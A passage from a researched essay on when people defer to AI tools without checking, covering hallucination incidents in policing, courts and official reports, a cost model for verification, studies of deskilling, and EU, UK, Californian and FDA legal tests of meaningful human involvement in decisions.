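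| Serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| Several police officers injured | One officer with hearing loss |

Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report* says the hallucination helped the police justify the ban. The false match first appeared in writing eight days after the decision, so it could have influenced only the second look on 24 October, not the original decision.

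Copilot may still have played a part earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, says, based on confidential evidence, that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. A senior commander had included some material from an AI search in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the commanders had them in mind when they decided what to recommend.

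Cooke and the Committee both attribute the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports a view one already holds. This differs from automation bias, in which people believe an output because a computer produced it. The officers may have accepted the output because it matched what they already thought. The two biases are hard to separate in practice, and Shaw and Nave's puzzles do not separate them either, because their chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people were already inclined to give.

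The group delegated far more of its decision to the police than the police can have delegated to Copilot. Cooke writes that the force made its case so emphatically that the group had "little or no option" but to accept it. The Committee adds that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record and that the group should have questioned what it heard.

Finding out where the false match came from took more than a month. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The Committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told Guildford about it before he gave evidence in January, although others in the force knew by then. He has since stepped down, and the police complaints body has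 begun investigating the officers' conduct.

Guildford's answers matter for research as well as policing. He sincerely believed that no AI tool was involved when he defended a claim that came from one, so a survey would have recorded him as someone who did not rely on AI.

### A court order built on cases that did not exist

In American state courts, judges often sign orders that the winning side's lawyer has drafted. This saves time, and it was effectively a form of delegation long before lawyers had chatbots. The Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with such an order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025).

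A trial court refused to reopen a woman's divorce after she argued that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The husband's lawyer appeared to have written the court's order, which relied on two cases that did not exist. The appeals court said only that generative AI had possibly produced the invented cases. It never became public which program, if any, the lawyer had used or what the lawyer had typed into it.

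The lawyer could have looked up the cases before she submitted the draft. The judge or the judge's staff could also have checked them before the judge signed the draft, making it a decision that bound both parties. The wife pointed out the problem on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not answer the point, and her brief to the appeals court contained 11 further citations that were either invented or irrelevant. One was an invented case cited to support her request that the wife pay her client's legal fees.

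The appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. It did not decide whether the wife had been right about the divorce. The refusal may have been legally correct, and an accurate draft might have led to the same result. But no court had ever accepted the reasons in the order before the judge adopted them.

The judge may well not have known that AI was involved. The draft came from a lawyer, who has a duty not to mislead the court, so the judge had no obvious reason to read it with whatever caution they would have applied to a chatbot's answer.

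### Invented references in reports and court filings

Official reports have had the same problem. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government on the system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic in Sydney, had noticed references to works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. In May of that year, journalists at the American news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting, and AI is the likely but unconfirmed explanation. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end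 of 2025 it contained several hundred decisions from many countries, but it does not show how common the problem is.

### Which failures become visible

Each of these cases came to light because somebody had a strong reason to investigate. The grant recipients sued, and a former official had to testify. Cooke's team interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents. The wife in Georgia wanted her divorce reopened. But when the purchasing manager rejects supplier C because of a false claim in her report, supplier C will probably never see the report, and nobody else has much reason to check it.

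Some errors are also much easier to prove than others. Anyone can show that a match never took place or that a case is missing from the law reports, but only someone who has read the whole file can show that a summary left out the one document that mattered. Suppose AI tools put an invented case into 100 court filings and leave an important real case out of another 100. If opponents and judges expose half of the inventions but only one in a hundred of the omissions, the public record will contain 50 inventions and one omission. A reader of that record would conclude that invention is the main danger, although the two errors were equally common.

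The record doesn't include the successes either. A police officer who asked Copilot about a fixture and got the right answer would not have appeared in an inspector's letter. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of failures without knowing how many filings, reports and briefings people prepare with AI. A rising count could mean that more people are using the tools, that the tools are making more mistakes, or that opposing lawyers have learned to look for mistakes.

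Even so, the cases show how an error passes from one person to another. In West Midlands it went from the person who ran the search to the commander who wrote the report, and then to the senior officers who approved it. In Georgia it went from the lawyer to the judge. At each step the text had fewer signs of where it came from, and an experiment with one person and one chatbot will miss this.

Estimating how often tools go wrong at work requires checking outputs that nobody has complained about. The Home Office's 9 per cent comes from a small pilot, but it is the only error rate here based on such checks. Specialists read every summary, including the ones that looked fine. A council or company could do the same with a random sample of a hundred old files.

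## When is it reasonable to defer without checking?

A purchasing manager who asks for a research report to save time would lose most of that time if she verified every sentence. Many people who never open a source may therefore be making a sensible choice. That depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much work it takes to find one.

### What a check is worth

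Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of the check. The manager should check the claim when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an employee can check an AI tool's claim using $5 worth of her time. The check catches 90 per cent of errors, and an uncaught error costs her firm $200. If the claim has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, checking saves an expected 0.05 × 0.9 × $200 = $9, which is more than the check costs, so she should check. At 2 per cent, the expected saving is only $3.60, so she should defer without checking. She breaks even when the chance of error is about 2.8 per cent.

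If her report contains 40 such claims, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. She would still lose money by checking them all, because 40 checks cost $200 and save an average of $144. It is therefore reasonable for her to leave each claim unchecked, but not to believe that the whole report is right.

In practice, some claims matter far more than others. Suppose the average loss is still about $200, but three claims would each cost $2,500 if wrong, because her choice of supplier depends on them, and the other 37 would cost about $13.50 each. Checking one of the three is worth $45, and checking one of the others is worth 24 cents. She should spend $15 checking the three and accept the rest without checking.

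Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller version of the rule that includes the worker's chance of correcting an error she finds and the cost of redoing the work. If the manager corrects 75 per cent of the errors she finds, and each attempt costs $20, the $200 in the formula falls to $200 × 0.75 − $20 = $130. At a 5 per cent error rate, the check is then worth $5.85, barely more than it costs.

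Their model also shows how a better tool can leave an employer worse off. Under the earlier simple rule, if an error costs the firm $200 but costs the manager personally only $120, a check at a 5 per cent error rate is worth $5.40 to her. That is more than the $5 it costs, so she checks, and only 0.5 per cent of claims stay wrong. If the tool's error rate falls to 4 per cent, a check is worth only $4.32 to her, so she rationally stops checking and all 4 per cent stay wrong. The firm's average cost per claim rises from $6 (the check plus the surviving errors) to $8.

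### Can users tell which claims to check?

The manager can find the claims that matter by asking whether she would still choose supplier B if each one were false. She knows what her firm needs, so she can probably do this for any claim in the report. She would still choose B if the sales growth figure were wrong, but not if the safety certificate had lapsed. The method fails for facts the report leaves out, such as the warehouse fire.

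It is harder to tell which claims are likely to be wrong. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could adjust an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance. They adjusted 60 per cent of the least accurate estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentile points, and 64 per cent of the others. Their adjustments to the least accurate estimates were also smaller.

A model's own uncertainty may be a better guide. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that passed questions to people when the model's confidence was low. The model was wrong on 76 of 122 such questions, so low confidence was a sign of likely error. But on those 76, people who saw the model's two leading answers did no better than people who saw none, and more than half the time they adopted a wrong answer from the model.

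### When the tool is more accurate than the person

The main argument for deference is that a person who overrides a more accurate tool usually makes the decision worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), using 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

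People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46).

One team tested people on different tasks, using the same set-up and an AI of the same accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent, so participants would have gained four percentage points by accepting all of the AI's verdicts. At classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the tool.

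These experiments mostly predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second figure also rests on just 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Still, the pattern is much the same as in the earlier experiments, and the two sets of papers are almost entirely separate. Greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research which found that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but that their reliance increases by less than the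 improvement warrants.

However, overriding a tool on a hunch is different from checking it. The hotel participants had only their own impression of a review to set against the software's verdict, whereas the manager can open a public register. The cost rule leaves out the harm a bad check can do, which is to reject a claim that was right. If f is the chance of that, and a wrongful rejection also costs L, the rule becomes

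p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × L > c

If the tool has a 2 per cent error rate, a manager who wrongly rejects only 2 per cent of true claims loses $3.92 from those rejections and gains $3.60 from the errors she catches, so checking leaves her worse off even if it costs nothing. But looking a claim up in the register should almost never lead her to reject a true one. The meta-analyses are therefore good evidence against second-guessing a stronger tool, but much weaker evidence against looking things up.

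### Unknown error rates and rare errors

All of this assumes that the manager knows p, but she has no figure for her own question. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested four models on work from regulated firms. One of them scored 92.7 per cent across all the tasks but only 31.9 per cent on reconciliation (checking whether financial records agree). A $20 check would be worth only $13 if she used that model's overall error rate, but $123 if she used its error rate on reconciliation.

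She can't easily estimate p by sampling either. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool's error rate is below the break-even 2.8 per cent, she would have to check more than 100 claims and find no errors, which would cost over $500. She could ask the tool how sure it is, but its stated confidence may be wrong. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gets harder as errors become rarer. On a test of about 14,000 questions, an evaluator could measure a model's accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points, but could measure the gap between its confidence and its accuracy only to within about 2.8 points.

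The best answer to this objection is that she rarely needs to know p precisely. For the three claims that would each cost $2,500, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.22 per cent, and few tools can be relied on to do better than that. For the 37 minor claims, checking is worthwhile only above 41 per cent. Not knowing p matters mostly for claims of intermediate importance.

People also check less well when what they are looking for is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer, and in one study they missed more than half when 10 per cent of the items were targets. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for letters with the help of boxes from a mock AI model. The more accurate the boxes were, the more often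 people accepted one drawn around the wrong letter.

In the cost rule, d then falls along with p. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent, and the share of errors that the manager catches drops from 90 to 50 per cent. The errors she misses would double, from 0.5 to 1 per cent of claims. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verification can become more expensive as output becomes more accurate.

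The letter experiment did not produce that outcome, though it is possible. Participants' overall accuracy rose with the accuracy of the boxes, because the tool made fewer mistakes for them to miss. The effect also comes from scanning many items for something rare. Opening one source to confirm one claim is a narrower task, and rarity may well matter less there.

### Errors that many users share

Suppose 1,000 managers ask whether supplier B is solvent. If each uses a different tool with an independent 2 per cent error rate, about 20 of them will get a wrong answer. If they all use one tool with the same error rate, and it gives everyone the same answer, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 will be misled. Each manager's own risk is the same in both cases, so she has no extra reason to check, but a thousand firms could lose the same supplier in the same week. *Monoculture Robust Learning*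 (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal version of this argument, in which a scoring rule that suits each decision-maker can leave society worse off when they all adopt it.

Shared errors also weaken the common check of asking again. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68)). Asking another company's model has the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in some models' training data, which would affect those figures.

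Models may agree on wrong answers partly because some questions would mislead anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on what they assume about independent models, and on which models and questions they include. A shared error may also be easier to fix, since one user who notices it can get it corrected for everyone. But someone has to check for errors, and each of the 1,000 managers has a reason to leave that to the others.

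### Cheap writing and scarce attention

AI also gives people more to check. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers of research papers who know each author's reputation, defined as the chance that the author's paper is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it unchecked. On average, ignoring the paper is worth 0, verifying it is worth rV − c, and trusting it is worth rV − (1 − r)D, where r is the author's reputation, V is the value of using a correct result, c is the cost of verification and D is the damage from using a wrong result.

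A reader should verify instead of trusting when (1 − r)D is greater than c. This is the manager's cost rule with a perfect check, since 1 − r is the chance of an error. Kuhle adds a lower limit, because a paper is worth verifying only if rV is greater than c. Readers therefore verify authors of middling reputation, ignore those below them and trust those above. If V is $100 and D is $200, the band narrows quickly as checks become dearer:

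| Cost of a check | Ignore below | Verify | Trust above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | 10–95% | 95% |
| $40 | 40% | 40–80% | 80% |
| $60 | 60% | 60–70% | 70% |

When a check costs about $67, readers stop checking, and they trust everyone above 67 per cent and ignore everyone else. As papers become easier to write, authors produce more of them, but readers have no more attention than before. Each check takes time that a reader could have spent on another paper, so its real cost rises towards that point. Readers still verify the same number of papers, but the share they verify falls towards zero.

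Readers might instead ask an AI to summarise the literature and report the majority view. Suppose careful authors are right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, but 40 per cent of papers copy an AI's answer. If that answer is wrong, only 0.6 × 80 = 48 per cent of all papers are right, so the summary is wrong too. The same happens whenever more than 37.5 per cent of papers copy a wrong answer. Kuhle supports the assumption of shared errors with an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time.

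Kuhle's model is theoretical and has no data of its own. It also holds reputations fixed, although an established author who started to publish unchecked AI drafts would presumably become less reliable. The result reverses if AI reduces the work of verification faster than the work of writing. The band of authors whom readers check then widens to include unknown and established authors again. Kuhle does not estimate which kind of work is falling faster. Readers can already open a source quickly, but replicating an experiment still takes a long time.

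### Skills that fade

The cost rule treats each claim separately, but a person who always defers may become worse at checking. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then three more to solve alone. Those who had used AI got 57 per cent of the last three right, against 74 per cent for those who had not. The team had excluded people who solved too few of the first 12, which removed weak participants mainly from the group without AI. A second experiment avoided this problem by testing people beforehand, and the gap was smaller, at 71 per cent against 77. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked for answers, while those who had asked for hints scored 76 per cent.

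These participants solved the final problems minutes after losing the AI, so they may have been less practised or less willing to persist, without any lasting loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) gives the same caution about this and similar experiments.

The best-known evidence from professional work concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent on days without AI in the three months after.

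The number of examinations also nearly doubled, because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. That suggests other causes, such as workload or a different mix of patients, although the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

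A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period with AI and 27.2 per cent after it. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

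Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. This would reassure a hospital whose system fails for a month, but not a manager who uses a research tool every day and has to judge its output while still in the habit of deferring to it. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and others may have improved with time. Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

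### Choices without a right answer

The cost rule works only for decisions that have a right answer, and some do not. Suppose supplier A is cheaper, supplier C injures fewer workers, and the report ranks A first because the tool gave price twice the weight of safety. Even if all 40 claims are true, so that p is zero, the manager may still object to the ranking. The meta-analyses do not show whether she should defer, because they cover only results that researchers could score, a limit that Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

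She could set the weights herself and let the tool apply them, which it might do more consistently than she would across dozens of suppliers. This works well for many purchases, though for a box of pens she doesn't need weights at all. It works less well when she doesn't know her weights in advance. People sometimes discover how much they care about injuries only when they read about one, and a safety score of 8 out of 10 doesn't describe any injuries.

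## Where does the law place the line between advising and deciding?

The law mostly lets a purchasing manager adopt a report's ranking without reading the report, because her own firm bears the loss. It is stricter when a decision affects someone else, such as a borrower, an employee or a benefit claimant. Some laws give that person extra rights if software made the decision. Others restrict such decisions or regulate the software. All of these laws need some way to distinguish advice from a decision.

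The arthritis claim is a good test case. Suppose an official with full power to award the benefit reads a one-page AI summary that recommends nothing and leaves out the claimant's diary. She refuses the claim without opening the sixty-page file.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) limited when a human signature can take a decision outside this rule.

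A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that Article 22 applies under three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating a credit score, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. On the third condition, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. When a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is a decision, and SCHUFA makes that decision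 before anyone at the bank considers the application.

The German court had also pointed to a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the bank could not explain that logic because it did not know it. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The agency's decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

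Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. "In almost all cases" describes an agreement rate. Like an override rate, it can't show by itself that scores determine whether banks lend, because the bank might have refused most of those applicants on their payslips alone. The German court had separately found that scores normally do determine whether banks lend.

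This reasoning is harder to apply to a summary. A summary has no high or low value, so nobody can count how often a low one leads to refusal. The claimant would need other evidence that summaries determine outcomes, such as a comparison of what officials decide after reading different summaries of the same file.

SCHUFA also produced its scores for other organisations, so if the benefit office runs the tool itself, the question is again whether its official's involvement counts. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that the involvement must be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should "consider all the relevant data". The official has the authority and presumably the competence, but she considered only what the tool selected.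 By that standard the refusal was probably automated, though the guidance does not bind the courts.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as health. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can settle particular kinds of case by regulation.

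LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for public bodies by London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, warns against treating human review as a formality and asks for a competent reviewer who acts in good time. This guidance does not settle the official's case. The official's office could point out that she read carefully, applied the correct rule and weighed the evidence in front of her. The claimant could answer that the tool had chosen that evidence. The claimant seems to have the better argument, because the official could not weigh a diary she did not know about, but the Act's wording does not guarantee that the claimant would win.

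If the refusal was solely automated, the office must tell the claimant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Because her claim involves health data, the office would also need her explicit consent or a specific legal justification on grounds of public interest. If the official's involvement was meaningful, none of these rules applies. If a court accepted the official's involvement as meaningful too readily, the claimant would therefore lose the rights designed to help her raise her diary, which nobody had considered. She could still use the ordinary appeal process, and LOTI notes that other duties of review and transparency often apply.

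The same Act has a different test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under this test, the official's decision would clearly not be entirely automated, because she could have opened the file or awarded the benefit. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this test concerns formal authority, while the test for everyone else concerns something closer to real authority.

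### The exemption for preparatory work in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool itself and treats some uses as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for public benefits. But Article 6(3) exempts a tool from this category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A tool can qualify for the exemption if it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, and the Act's preamble gives indexing and searching files as examples. Tools that profile people are never exempt.

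The vendor of a summarisation tool could plausibly call its work preparatory, since a summary comes before the assessment and recommends nothing. The vendor is also the first to judge whether the exemption applies. But the official would have reached the opposite decision if her summary had included the diary, so the summary materially influenced the outcome. The claimant could also argue that condensing her medical evidence is profiling, although selecting sentences from a file is not clearly the same as evaluating her health.

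Article 14 requires high-risk tools to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a tool must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The Article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the tool provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Awareness may not help much, since doctors in the Pakistani trial were still susceptible to flawed suggestions after a course on AI.

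These duties do not yet apply. An amending law came into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### California's two tests

The clearest definition of human involvement is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she meets three conditions:

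- she knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- she reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- she has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The official would fail the second condition, because the file was relevant and she did not read it. But the regulations do not cover government bodies, and their list of significant decisions includes loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare but not public benefits. A bank clerk who refused a loan after reading only an AI summary of the application would be covered. The bank could reply that the summary contained everything relevant, but the clerk could not have known this without looking at the application.

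According to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*, businesses must comply with these rules from 1 January 2027. The rules include requirements to notify people before using the technology and to handle requests to opt out or to learn how the business used it.

California's other test is in the No Robo Bosses Act, a law on discipline and dismissal that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate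 the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that uses an employee's timecards to identify him as chronically absent. If his personnel file shows that he was on protected leave, the employer cannot discipline him based on the software's finding.

A manager who dismissed a worker after reading only an AI summary of his file would almost certainly break this law, because she relied at least primarily on the summary and did not corroborate it. Her employer might argue that the law does not cover summaries, since it applies to systems that produce "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". That argument seems weak, because a summary is simplified almost by definition.

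The law will be harder to apply to a manager who read the summary and also spoke briefly to a supervisor. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) says that the law does not define "primarily relies" and that courts will probably have to interpret it. However, once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that kept no record of what the manager read will find this difficult.

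The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $60 of a manager's time, an employer that skips reviews saves money on average unless the authorities penalise more than 12 per cent of its violations. The employer risks more than the civil penalty, however, because the authorities can also go to court and seek punitive damages and legal fees. Workers cannot sue under the law themselves. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) records earlier versions of the bill that would have let them sue for damages, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

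The law also leaves out hiring. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). A recruiter who adopts an AI ranking of candidates therefore has to consult the privacy regulations, which do cover job opportunities.

### Medical software and the chance to review

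The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must classify advisory software by its intended use. If software that supports medical decisions meets four criteria in a 2016 statute, it is not a medical device and the FDA's device rules do not apply to it. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

Under the first two criteria, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and must work with medical information such as patient records and clinical guidelines. Under the third, it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. The fourth criterion, the closest to a test of delegation, is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

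The FDA says that software that gives a single specific directive normally fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its example is software that suggests a particular approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems can also qualify, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

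Suppose a doctor reads an AI summary of a patient's record and accepts the treatment it suggests without opening the record. The software can still meet the fourth criterion if it explains the basis for its suggestion well enough for her to review it, because the test concerns whether the software is intended to let her do so, not whether she does. People open the sources of AI answers so rarely that an opportunity to review is poor evidence that anyone has done so. But a regulator that classifies software before doctors use it cannot know how each of them will behave.

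A new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Where the answers differ

The table shows the result of each test for the official who read only the summary. Where a law does not cover benefit claims, the middle column shows the result for someone who did the same in a job the law covers.

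| Test | Is reading the summary enough? | Does the test cover a benefit claim? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Probably not | Yes |
| UK, general rule | Unclear | Yes |
| UK, intelligence services | Yes | No |
| EU, AI Act Article 6(3) | Depends on the tool's influence | Yes, from December 2027 |
| California, privacy regulations | No | No |
| California, dismissal law | No | No |
| US, FDA guidance | Yes, if the software lets her review the basis | No |

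California's two tests are the most specific, and the official would fail both. Neither applies to her, though, and the result of the British test, which does, is the hardest to predict.

Small changes to the case affect the answers differently. If every sentence of the summary linked to the file and she ignored the links, medical software of that design would be more likely to pass the FDA's test, but her position under the Californian tests would be the same. If the summary also recommended refusal, the SCHUFA reasoning would be easier to apply, because someone could count how often officials refuse after such a recommendation. If she read the whole file after the summary, she should satisfy every test of human involvement, even if the summary had already convinced her that the claim was weak and she gave the diary less weight as a result.

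The stricter tests could also remove much of the reason for using the tool. If the officials in the Home Office pilot had needed to read each asylum transcript in full, the summaries would have saved them little or no time.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

These laws rarely hold the person who signs a decision responsible. European and British data protection law places the main duties on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use personal data. California penalises the employer, and the FDA's device rules apply mostly to manufacturers. An official who signs a decision may face disciplinary action, but the claimant's dispute is with the office. The office can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software either, at least if other courts follow the humanities grants ruling, in which the court treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own.

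The SCHUFA judgment gave the tool's provider duties of its own, but SCHUFA was a controller that built scores from its own data. A vendor whose software summarises the office's files on the office's instructions is usually a processor, with narrower duties. The office therefore remains the main target of legal claims, even if the vendor's software caused the error.

Compensation for injury follows other rules, and the most developed discussion of them is in medicine. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain and consults an AI system, as her department's guideline requires. She believes the system diagnoses more accurately than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76 per cent likelihood of condition A, 13 per cent of B, and 11 per cent for all other conditions combined. The patient's symptoms broadly fit A, so she treats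 him for A. But he has condition E, and the treatment for A is dangerous for patients with E.

Under the usual negligence principles, the doctor is at fault if a specialist in emergency medicine would have made the right decision. Holm and colleagues think this is unfair to her, since her employer told her to use the system and gave her good reason to trust it. Overruling it might feel much like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. They argue that doctors in her position will predictably rely too much on AI advice and that doing so is usually not negligent, though accepting obviously flawed advice could be.

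That is fair to the doctor but may encourage deferring to the tool. If courts excused doctors who followed a tool but not those who overruled it, doctors would have the same reason to defer that Martínez Cristóbal attributed to Spanish officials.

The patient also has to decide whom to sue. Holm and colleagues explain that in England he could sue the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care, and possibly the developer. He would have to prove that someone breached a duty and that the breach caused his injury. This is difficult when nobody can explain in ordinary language why the system favoured condition A.

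New EU product liability rules should make it easier to claim against developers. They apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Because the rules treat software as a product, an injured person can claim from the maker without proving negligence, but must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm. The rules cover injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. The patient might therefore have a claim against the developer under these rules, but the woman who lost her benefit would not.

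Holm and colleagues prefer no-fault compensation, under which a public scheme pays for unexpected injuries and nobody has to prove who was to blame. The patient would not have to trace the error through the doctor, the hospital and the software. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Patients there receive payment if the injury was not a necessary part or an ordinary consequence of their treatment, and in exchange they cannot sue for damages. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that more people would qualify for compensation, so costs would probably rise. Critics also argue that such schemes weaken the deterrent against careless treatment. A developer that did not contribute to the fund would have little financial reason to fix its tool.

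### Can people provide the oversight that the law requires?

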